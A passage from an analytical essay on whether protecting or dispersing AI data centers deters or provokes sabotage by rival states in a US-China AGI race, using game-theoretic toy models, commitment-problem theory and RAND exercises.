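The remaining parts of the plan are better intelligence on foreign programs and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr expects these to make desperate action less likely, because a government that knows where it stands and is keeping up has less to fear. The investment could have the opposite effect on China if the United States were well ahead. China might think the United States was protecting its data centers so that it could spend heavily to keep its lead without being sabotaged. Resilient Equilibrium works best between rivals that are nearly level, which is roughly the situation Mazarr predicts, with superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly.

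Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try to avoid relying on any particular course of events. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward, so a government need not launch its missiles on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare in a similar spirit for the whole transition to AGI. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Their aim is for the country to avoid disaster and keep its options open whoever reaches AGI first.

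The second task matters more to a rival that receives a disclosure. A Chinese government that was confident it could counter new American weapons would have less need to destroy the laboratories that might invent them. Frelinger and Mueller write about American policy, but their argument also applies to China, and AGI Rideout might be most stabilizing if both countries adopted it. It would fail if the weapons arrived faster than anyone could counter them, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

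### Is a surviving AI program like a secure second strike?

Mazarr treats resilience as partly analogous to guaranteed retaliation, which he considers the true source of peace during the Cold War. The analogy is loose because destroying a country's data centers does not destroy its submarines or missiles, so the United States or China could retaliate even if none of its AI chips survived. Protecting the chips might preserve some military power if the armed forces relied on AI to find targets or run their communications, but it mainly makes the attack less likely to achieve its purpose.

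A surviving AI program would also be of little use for retaliating in kind. Mueller, drawing on the critique written with Rehman and Mazarr, notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI sector to destroy its opponent's, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. Threatening to wreck that state's data centers in return would do little to deter it.

The larger difference is that an AI program that survives an attack can go on to produce the advantage the rival was trying to prevent. Surviving missiles can be used to punish the attacker, but surviving does not make them more capable.

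A country might keep 50,000 AI chips in a bunker too deep for a rival's missiles and sealed off from its hackers. The chips might hold spare copies of the models that run the country's air defenses, payment systems and power grid, and sit mostly idle unless an attack destroys the main sites. Or they might run day and night to train a superintelligence. In either case, the rival would have the same small chance of destroying the bunker and would face the same consequences for trying. But leaving the backup system alone carries almost no risk, while the training run may become more dangerous every month.

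Let q be the chance that an attack stops the program, H the harm the rival expects if it leaves the program alone, and K the harm it expects from attacking, including any retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if q × H exceeds K. Disclosing the bunker lowers q, but H depends on what the bunker contains. If H is ten times K, the rival will be deterred only if the disclosure leaves it believing that its chance of success is below 10 percent. If H is a thousand times K, the chance has to be below 0.1 percent. Protection is therefore a weak deterrent when the rival fears enormous harm, much as sabotage is a weak deterrent under MAIM because the prize is enormous.

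Mueller warns that leaders weigh an attack against the alternative, and cites Japan's leaders, who in 1941 were desperate enough to start a disastrous war. Mueller finds it plausible that a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the AI race might be similarly desperate.

The owner could also change the bunker's purpose by loading different software, which nobody can do with a missile silo. In another chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI look so alike that inspectors could not tell them apart without learning economic or military secrets. Inspectors would face a similar problem with a backup system. So a rival that accepted the owner's description today would still have to worry that the owner might change the system's use by next year.

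### Could a rival tolerate a program it cannot stop?

The political scientist James Fearon gives the strongest reason a rival might find the disclosure stabilizing. He argues in the same volume that advanced AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a much weaker state can deter an invasion. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against conquest. Similarly, AI could make the American economy and armed forces far stronger than China's without making it safe to invade China.

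A country could escape this situation only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used or by intercepting almost everything that survived. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If an attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is only about 37 percent. A real plan could succeed despite some failures, and its steps would not be independent, but a single missed submarine could still destroy several cities.

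The defender can make an attack harder by using decoys or choosing its movements at random, since even a superintelligence could not predict a private coin toss. It can also isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Fearon expects any disruption from a cyberattack to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government.

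Missile defense has a similar problem. A country that feared for its deterrent could build missiles that maneuver unpredictably, send underwater drones toward ports, or smuggle bombs into the other country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defense probably contributed to that decision.

Fearon concludes that the chance of a sudden, decisive military advantage is too small to justify preemptive attacks. If he is right, China does not have to stop an American training run to survive as an independent state. H in the algebra above is then much smaller than MAIM's defenders suppose, and a disclosure that lowers q may be enough to prevent an attack.

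But nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state values. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and suggests that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A rival might therefore want to stop a program that threatened its influence but not its survival. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the smaller stakes would make attacking a nuclear power harder to justify.

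Other writers are less confident that nuclear deterrence would last. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to destroy almost all of an enemy's nuclear forces, and that this would be enough if the attacker were willing to accept the damage from the remaining retaliation. Fearon would reply that no government could know beforehand how much damage it would suffer. That uncertainty should discourage most leaders from attacking, but it may reassure the potential victim less, because the victim also cannot be sure that the attack would fail.

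Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike before the other side adapted, and that fear of such a strike could be dangerous in an intense crisis. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. So a rival can find a protected AI program tolerable only if it shares Fearon's confidence in nuclear weapons. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official perceptions suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, but notes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

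Even complete confidence in nuclear deterrence would not reassure a rival that feared the American government would lose control of its AI. A threat to destroy American cities may restrain that government, but it would not keep an AI under the government's control. Fearon takes no considered position on AI systems that pursue their own goals.

### The argument that an AI race has no second strike

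Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In Tan's model, preemption means deploying AGI before the other side does, not attacking anyone. Two players compete for a prize worth V. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first player to deploy gets most of the prize and the follower gets a share, S. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

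The catastrophe would hit both players equally, so its size does not affect whether a player does better by leading or following. Deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2S) × π × V exceeds I.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is zero, deployment costs 1, and AGI has an even chance of being safe. Each player would then prefer to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 2. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each player, deployment has a negative expected payoff unless the prize is worth more than 102. Between 2 and 102, in what Tan calls the "suicide region," both players race even though they expect to lose by it. Raising the loss from catastrophe to 1,000 leaves the first threshold at 2 but raises the second to 1,002, so a worse catastrophe only widens the region.

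Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive because the other side also fears retaliation. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more a country would need to gain from a first strike before attempting one. Tan argues that waiting is not safe in the AI race, because a rival that deploys a safe AGI will dominate the follower, which then has no credible second strike, and a rival that deploys an unsafe one will ruin both.

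Because the model leaves out sabotage, it fairly describes the competition that remains once neither program can be struck. A disclosure that persuades a rival to give up on attack may therefore persuade it to race harder, since racing is the only way left to avoid coming second. The denial reading would then be correct that the rival won't attack, but it would underestimate the pace of development. The owner might also speed up in response, even though it no longer feared a strike.

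Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower kept 40 percent of the prize in the example, the threshold for deploying first would rise from 2 to 10, and if it kept half, neither player would gain by going first. Fearon's argument challenges this assumption. If nuclear weapons preserve the follower's independence, the winner does not take all, and the prize is smaller than Tan's model assumes. Tan's algebra cannot settle that disagreement. The model also begins with the race already under way. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that two sides can sustain cooperation from the start if the expected harm from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, exceeds the advantage of being first.

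### When the denial reading holds

The stabilizing reading is most convincing when an attacker has a lot to lose. Mueller points out that an attacker with almost nothing to lose has little reason not to try, however slim the odds. A country could lose an enormous amount by launching a missile strike on another nuclear power, so even moderate protection might be enough to deter it. It may lose very little by attempting a hack, especially if it expects to stay hidden. A rival could therefore accept that bombing a site is futile and keep probing its software every day.

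The protection must also cover the whole program, since Mueller warns that a defense which leaves some weak points exposed may have little value. The size and variety of the American AI industry make this easier, but private companies may resist security measures that slow them down, and the government has limited influence over them. The protection should also be finished by the time the rival learns of it, because the rival may attack a half-built bunker when it would be deterred by a completed one.

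A rival must then be able to accept whatever capacity survives. This is easier if the rival trusts its own nuclear forces, expects to stay close behind in AI, and does not think the project is likely to escape human control. Almost any rival could accept backup capacity for hospitals and air defense, but only one that shares Fearon's view of nuclear weapons or Mazarr's expectation of slow, uneven progress could accept a training run aimed at superintelligence. Mueller's chapter assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that countries will need more than a few years to use it widely. If AGI comes sooner or spreads faster, rivals will have less time to adjust.

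China might meet most of these conditions if it chose what Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies lead the research and concentrating on making better use of the results. It would then have no wish to destroy American data centers and might not much mind missile defenses around them. But it would depend on espionage to get the results, so tighter computer security could worry it far more than physical defenses.

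## When does a disclosure tell a rival that time to act is running out?

A government that would leave a finished bunker alone may attack the same bunker while workers are still digging it. News of the digging shows that an attack could still succeed, but probably could not once the bunker is finished. Israeli officials discussing Iran's nuclear sites called this later, protected stage a "zone of immunity". A rival that reads a disclosure this way attacks early because it expects the protection to work.

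The owner could promise to use the protected computers only for harmless purposes. Political scientists have a well-developed explanation of why such a promise might fail to calm the rival even if the owner means it.

### Why a promise may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so if two governments agree on who would probably win, some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. They may fail to reach it because each knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has an incentive to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both prefer the settlement to war, but one will later have reason to break it and nobody can force that state to comply.

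Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem. In the model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state may be willing to concede everything today, but the declining state knows that once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. If the declining state's coming loss of power is large compared with the damage it would suffer in a war, no concession today can make up for that loss, and it does better to fight while its chances are good.

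The two sides understand each other. The declining state fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival, though it may not expect that rival ever to attack.

One of Fearon's examples is Germany before the First World War, whose leaders thought Russian military power was growing dangerously. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, feared that this would break up its empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growing power made them more willing to risk that it would not. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war on its own.

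Suppose the United States starts burying a data center and tells China that the site will hold only backup systems for hospitals and air defense. While the site is still open to attack, China can enforce that promise itself. Once the site is finished, an American government could start a training run for superintelligence there, and China could only protest. The officials who made the promise may be sincere, but they cannot bind their successors. China might therefore have reason to attack a site that it believes to be harmless.

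More openness does not cure this problem, because in Fearon's model there is no ambiguity to clear up. The collection by Kreps and colleagues raises the hope that a more transparent race might be more stable, but that hope rests on the idea that ambiguity leads to miscalculation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to superintelligence. It says that more shared knowledge about leading AI systems would probably make war less likely, but warns that a country that learned more about its rival's progress might become more alarmed.

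The post also argues that advanced AI makes commitment unusually hard. Normally a country that breaks a treaty loses trade and allies, which gives it some reason to keep its word. The author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others. If it did, other countries could not punish it for breaking a promise, even together.

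### How large and fast the shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how far power has to shift before bargaining fails. Each side can secure something by fighting, but because fighting is destructive, the two amounts add up to less than the whole. The difference is the surplus the two sides can divide if they avoid war. War follows when power shifts by more than that surplus from one period to the next.

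In a simple version with two patient states, let D be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d the fraction of the contested prize that a war would destroy. The declining state fights if D × (1 − d) exceeds d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state fights only if the rising state's chance of winning will increase by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough, because D cannot exceed 1.

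That is reassuring about open war between nuclear powers, which could easily destroy more than half of what they were competing for, but less so about sabotage, which destroys much less. The figures apply only loosely to sabotage, because a war in Powell's model ends with one side eliminated, and losing a data center would not eliminate anyone.

Powell also describes how the cost of staying ready can lead to war. A state that must keep buying forces indefinitely to protect the status quo may decide that one attempt to remove the threat would be cheaper. A rival that wanted to stay able to sabotage a hardened AI program would need heavier weapons, better hackers and more recruited insiders each time the owner improved its defenses. So the protection might give the rival a reason to act early, even if the rival could always overcome the defenses by spending enough.

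A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected it to let them make matching gains, which left them less reason to fight. The owner of a protected site could similarly offer to limit the number of chips inside, but this would work only if its rival could count them.

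AI might eventually make promises easier to keep. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let countries make binding commitments. The LessWrong post suggests better lie detection, or a superintelligence trained to refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. These tools would not help a government that had to decide what to do about a half-built bunker before they existed.

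### An illustration with two dates

An example with invented numbers shows how protection can change the timing of an attack. A rival can attack an AI project now, or wait until it learns what the project is for and then decide. Let q be the chance that the project is dangerous, L the rival's loss if a dangerous project succeeds, and c the rival's loss from attacking, including any retaliation. An attack would stop the project with probability p₁ now and p₂ later.

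Compared with never attacking, an attack now is worth p₁ × q × L − c, because the rival incurs c even if the project is harmless. Waiting is worth q × (p₂ × L − c), because the rival then attacks and incurs c only if the project proves dangerous. If p₂ × L is less than c, a later attack would not be worth making, and waiting is worth zero.

As long as a later attack would still be worthwhile, attacking now is the better choice when

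p₁ − p₂ > (c / L) × (1 − q) / q.

The left side is how much the rival's chance of success falls if it waits. The right side measures the benefit of not attacking a harmless project. With L at 100, c at 20 and q at 0.4, the right side is 0.3, so the rival attacks at once if waiting would lower its chance of success by more than 30 percentage points.

| State of the protection | Chance of success now | Chance of success later | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Rival's best choice |
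|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none planned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 | 24 | Wait, then attack if the project is dangerous |
| Under construction | 0.8 | 0.3 | 12 | 4 | Attack now |
| Finished but partial | 0.3 | 0.3 | −8 | 4 | Wait, then attack if the project is dangerous |
| Finished and strong | 0.15 | 0.15 | −14 | 0 | Never attack |

Disclosing protection is dangerous when the protection is unfinished. If a completed bunker would leave an attacker a 30 percent chance of success, a rival attacks immediately while the bunker is under construction, but not once it is complete. The rival's later prospects are equally poor in both cases, but its prospects today are much better against the unfinished site. Because the rival attacks before learning what the project is for, six in ten such attacks would hit a harmless project.

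A more ambitious design makes the construction period more dangerous for the owner. If the finished bunker would cut an attack's chance of success to 15 percent instead of 30, waiting is worth nothing to the rival, while attacking now is still worth 12. To reach the safety of the bottom row, the owner must pass through a period in which the rival has a strong reason to strike, unless the rival fails to notice the work or would lose too much by attacking.

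The rival's decision therefore depends heavily on the cost of attacking. With the other numbers unchanged, the rival attacks the unfinished site if the cost is below 32 and leaves it alone if the cost is above 32. A missile strike on a nuclear power may well cost more than that, and a concealed hack may cost far less. Even a hack with only a 30 percent chance of success would be worth making at once if it cost 2 and the new protection was about to cut that chance to 10 percent. So a rival that sees its time to act running out is more likely to respond first with a burst of covert sabotage than with a bombing raid.

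The rival's decision also depends on q, the probability it assigns to the project being dangerous. If q is 20 percent, the rival waits even while the bunker is being built, but above about 29 percent it attacks. As q approaches 1, the right side of the inequality approaches zero, so any decline in the chance of success, however small, justifies attacking now. This is close to Fearon's case, in which the declining state knows what is coming and has nothing to learn by waiting. The disclosure may also change q, which the example holds fixed.

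### Building speed and the time a rival needs to learn

The gap between the two dates represents how long the rival needs to learn the project's purpose. Suppose an attack initially has an 80 percent chance of success, and construction lowers that chance by 10 percentage points a month. A rival that can learn the purpose in one month would value waiting at 20 and attacking at 12, so it waits. A rival that needs five months is in the second row of the table, so it attacks. Waiting and attacking have equal value if the rival needs three months.

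This suggests that a closing window is most dangerous when hardening or dispersing the capacity takes long enough for the rival to organize an attack but not long enough for it to learn whether it needs to. Burying one of the largest data centers might take six to ten years, according to estimates by Hendrycks and colleagues and Epoch AI, which would give a competent intelligence service plenty of time to investigate before the rival's chances of successful sabotage fell very far. By contrast, an owner might cut a network off from the outside, or copy its models to existing sites, before the rival had decided anything.

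The example may make waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that the rival learns the truth for certain and that a dangerous project never succeeds before the second date. If such a project had an even chance of succeeding before then, waiting when no protection is expected would be worth only 12 to the rival, the same as attacking now. The example also treats a project as permanently dangerous or harmless, although the owner can change the software at any time.

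The example leaves out other factors that could make an attack less likely. The owner cannot stop digging, offer inspections or slow its research in return for being left alone. The rival's single attack stops the project for good, whereas Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay a project, which would be worth less to the rival. The example treats the rival as a single decision maker, but Powell shows that a faction in power may start a war that would leave the country as a whole worse off, if winning would help the faction stay in office.

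### Open and secret construction

The owner chooses whether to build protection and can consider the rival's response before starting. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) make that choice central to their account of preventive war. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. Others had attributed such shifts to economic growth and treated them as enough to cause preventive war. Debs and Monteiro show that if a rival can observe the investment decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment.

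An owner who knew the numbers in the table, and knew that the rival could see everything, would never start building protection. An announcement of half-built protection therefore probably comes from an owner who thinks the rival would not dare to attack. That owner may be right, or may have underestimated how frightened the rival is. It may also have no control over the announcement, as when a company describes a new site to investors without consulting anyone who thinks about deterrence.

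Secrecy can also lead to an attack. Debs and Monteiro argue that a government that can invest without detection may be tempted to complete a shift in power before its rival can react. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the government is investing.

Using the same invented numbers, let r be the rival's estimate of the chance that secret construction has begun, which would cut the rival's chance of success from 80 to 30 percent. Waiting is then worth 24 − 20r, and attacking now is still worth 12, so the rival attacks if r is above 60 percent. An owner that is building nothing could be attacked because its rival believes it would hide any construction.

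### Which governments are most likely to attack?

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. Their RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzes three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They judge a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

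That finding is a little surprising, since discussions of MAIM usually assume a lagging China would sabotage an American leader. The two-date example offers one possible explanation. A state that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do, so it has a better idea of how much it would lose if a rival caught up. It might also use its AGI to plan the attack or defend against retaliation, making the attack more likely to succeed and less harmful to itself. A state without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a guess about a technology nobody had yet built.

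If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous audience for a disclosure may be the country leading in AI. Suppose the United States reached AGI and China then announced that it was moving its main AI laboratories underground. American officials might see a last chance to keep their monopoly. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, advised policymakers to prepare for a similar decision by rehearsing when and how the United States might intervene to block a Chinese AGI program (CNAS 2026).

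In this framework, leaders' beliefs about AI matter as well as the technology itself. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, concluded from the RAND study that experts who explain to policymakers how much AI could change the world may add to the danger, because preventive attack becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter added that most people would still consider it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed. A disclosure about a protected site could therefore be safe while the rival's leaders regard AI as ordinary industrial policy and become dangerous if they stop seeing it that way.

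Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about states that are far behind. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Strong protection would remove both hopes. The bottom row of the table, where the rival never attacks, does not address this risk because it covers attacks on the project, not a war against the country that owns it.

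They regard this as a danger of superintelligence races in general, not of MAIM, which they think would reduce it by keeping projects visible and open to disruption. For their scenario to happen, Russia would have to accept the risk of its own destruction to avoid a domination that might never come. It seems that only a government convinced that superintelligence was close and that its owner would be merciless could accept that risk. But such a government might well conclude from a disclosure of strong protection that its last peaceful option was gone.

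### Evidence from game models and exercises

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Root finds that cooperation would give the two countries the highest economic growth, but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, because each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does.

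Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps people cooperate because anyone who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. In Fearon's counterexample, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and a player who dies in the first round cannot punish anyone in the second.

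A bunker's completion date may weaken restraint between rivals before the bunker is finished. If two states refrain from sabotage because each expects the other to retaliate later, their restraint depends on both remaining vulnerable to retaliation. When one is about to become immune, the other can no longer count on punishing it for sabotage, and both know this while the site can still be attacked.

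In the last of Root's games, the players also face risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems. Those risks could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. The prospects for cooperation are worse in Tan's model of preemptive deployment, because a player that holds back cannot avoid the catastrophe if its opponent goes ahead. Cooperation is easier to imagine if each country's restraint makes both safer, but restraint in the protected project would need to have that effect too, and the rival would have to believe that it did.

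Exercises with human participants give some idea of how officials might reason under a deadline. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots, in *Infinite Potential*. A simulated national security adviser led each discussion, and participants considered options from their staffs before recommending what to do.

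In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically plausible, and they wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

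Participants who believed in that advantage favored a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on the advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

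In the two-date example, waiting is valuable because the rival uses the time to learn. But a government that expects the window to close soon may want to bypass normal procedures, and so shorten or skip the deliberations in which someone might point out that the threat is doubtful. Participants' estimates of the time available also depended on how they defined AGI, so two officials reading the same report could disagree about whether there was a deadline.

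Two Moonshots is only indirect evidence about disclosure. The deadline came from a rival's research plan rather than from hardened facilities or computer security, so the participants feared losing a race more than losing the ability to stop one. All of them played American officials, and they faced no consequences for their recommendations. The exercise shows what kinds of belief push people toward drastic action, but six runs cannot show how often a real government would take it.

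### Does gradual progress leave time to wait?

Mazarr doubts that rivals will ever face a moment when they must act or lose everything, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Even where AI makes discoveries, people will need years to test them and turn them into manufactured goods. Some subjects, including biology and strategic decision making, may be too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. A rival that falls behind in one field could still match its competitors in another, and would have time to respond.

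The theory of commitment problems gives Mazarr some support. Powell discusses another model by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that itself adds to military power. Fearon found that they never fight if each small piece of territory changes the balance only slightly. The stronger side takes a little at a time, and although each concession invites another, the weaker side never gains by resisting. War becomes possible when one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. Powell adds that if war stays destructive, the shift in the balance has to be fairly large, at least d / (1 − d) in the notation above.

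If AI progress is smooth, a rival may never find a date on which war looks better than one more month of competition. But even if a research program improves in small steps for years, the chance of destroying it can drop sharply in the week its computers move underground. A rival that expects this drop may have reason to act before it happens, even if it doesn't believe superintelligence is near, because it may want to be able to stop the program later.

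Gradual progress still helps, because it makes that ability less valuable. If no single AI program can give its owner a decisive advantage, L is small, and the rival loses little by giving up the chance to attack. In the example, lowering L from 100 to 50 reduces the value of attacking an unfinished site from 12 to −4, so the rival leaves it alone. Mazarr's argument is therefore a better reason to think that a rival has less to fear from a protected program than to think that it will still have time to attack.

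The argument also depends on how fast AI progresses. Mazarr allows that a single profound threshold could change everything. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter would be about as close to such a threshold as AI development could come. Even smooth improvement can be too fast for an outside government, which might learn of several months' progress in a single intelligence report.

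Mazarr expects leaders on all sides to notice that progress is uneven and gradual, and expects this to calm them. Rendall and colleagues are less confident. Governments can count planes and missiles, but not AI capability, and the available tests of it are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A covert cyberattack could add to the confusion by leaving one side weaker than it knows. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. For a rival with such fears, a bunker's published opening date may be the only firm number available.

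## Would protection make an attack broader?

A rival that does not act while a program is exposed may still want to stop it later, but it would then have to use a heavier kind of attack, hit more targets, or threaten something else the owner values. How much an attack destroys is separate from when it happens. For example, a rival might hack one training run tomorrow or bomb forty buildings a year from now.

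### Closing the quiet options

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better security could make sabotage-based deterrence more dangerous. A government-backed AI project would probably have stronger defenses than today's laboratories, and could use many AI systems to fix flaws in its own software. AI-assisted surveillance could also hinder insider saboteurs. If neither hackers nor insiders could do much damage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable."

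Protection could lead to a broader attack even if quiet options still work for some rivals. One rival may lack the skill to break in, and another may break in but do too little harm to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. This slightly weakens their own argument, because if hacking was never likely to stop a large AI project, better security takes less away from rivals than it seems to.

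Delaney ranks possible attacks by severity and finds that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects fall far outside it. A rival whose hackers keep failing has to decide whether to escalate that far.

Suppose a rival expects to suffer 100 units of harm from a program if nobody stops it. A hack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the program and would bring the rival 5 units of harm, so its net benefit is 45 units. A missile strike has an 80 percent chance but would bring 60 units of harm, mostly from expected retaliation, so its net benefit is 20. The rival chooses the hack. If better security cuts the hack's chance of success to 10 percent, its net benefit falls to 5, and the rival prefers the missile strike.

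The result depends on how much the rival would lose by launching a missile strike. If the loss is below 35, the rival would have used missiles even before computer security improved. If it is above 75, the rival keeps hacking despite poor odds. Better security makes the rival switch from hacking to missiles only when the loss is between those figures. It doesn't make a missile strike more attractive than it was before, so it can lead to one only if the rival already thought a strike was better than doing nothing.

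Delaney points out that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI sites on American soil would seem less outlandish. Protecting those sites might therefore leave China with no acceptable option in peacetime but push it toward missiles during a war.

Mistakes also become more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. A hacker who breaks into that data center can discover the error and leave, but a missile strike cannot be undone, and the opponent may respond with nuclear weapons.

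### Hitting more targets

Dispersal gives the rival more sites to destroy with the same weapons. Suppose the program can continue from any one surviving site, and the rival strikes each site once, with an independent 90 percent chance of destroying it. The rival must destroy every site to stop the program, so its chance of success is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of sites.

| Number of sites | Chance of stopping the program with one strike per site | With two strikes per site |
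|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |

A rival limited to one strike per site may well give up when faced with ten sites. But a rival with enough missiles can recover its original 90 percent chance by firing twenty instead of one. So dispersal deters a rival that lacks the weapons for a large attack or is unwilling to launch one, while any other rival can work out from the number of sites how large its attack has to be.

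The table also assumes that one surviving site is enough to keep the program going. If the program needs at least five of its ten sites, the attacker only has to destroy six, and one strike at each of the ten gives it a 99.8 percent chance of doing so, which is better than its odds against a single site. A state that announces ten sites may therefore feel safer than it should, particularly if it wants to run thousands of AI researchers at once and cannot do that with a tenth of its computing power.

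If the program is instead concealed in one of ten similar buildings, a rival that cannot tell which one can strike each building once and still have a 90 percent chance of stopping the program. The other nine strikes hit buildings unrelated to it.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose all ten sites rely on the same kind of air defense, and the rival has a 90 percent chance of possessing a weapon that always gets past it. Its chance of destroying all ten is then 90 percent, rather than the 35 percent that independence would imply. Sites can also share an electricity grid, a software supplier or a design flaw in their chips. But the first strike may alert the other sites and make later strikes less likely to succeed. MIRI's Abecassis expects that operators could contain a spreading cyberattack on their hardware with a measure as simple as turning off the power.

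Anything the sites have in common is also a tempting target. A rival with a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten separate sites would do better to attack one thing they all need, if its chance of disabling that is higher. Barnett and Scher list chip supply chains and data centers among the more extreme targets of sabotage, and Delaney's list includes the power grid. Attacking a grid involves fewer targets than attacking ten data centers, but it affects every home and hospital connected to the grid. The owner can make such an attack less tempting by giving its sites separate power, suppliers and software, which costs more than building the same data center ten times.

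Two wars in 2026 offer some evidence. In October, Ukraine struck three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and halted two of them, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* notes that repairs will reportedly take months. Yandex had spread its data centers over six sites but kept all three of its supercomputers in the buildings that Ukraine hit, so the surviving sites did little for its AI work. Russia will struggle to replace the supercomputers' American-designed chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

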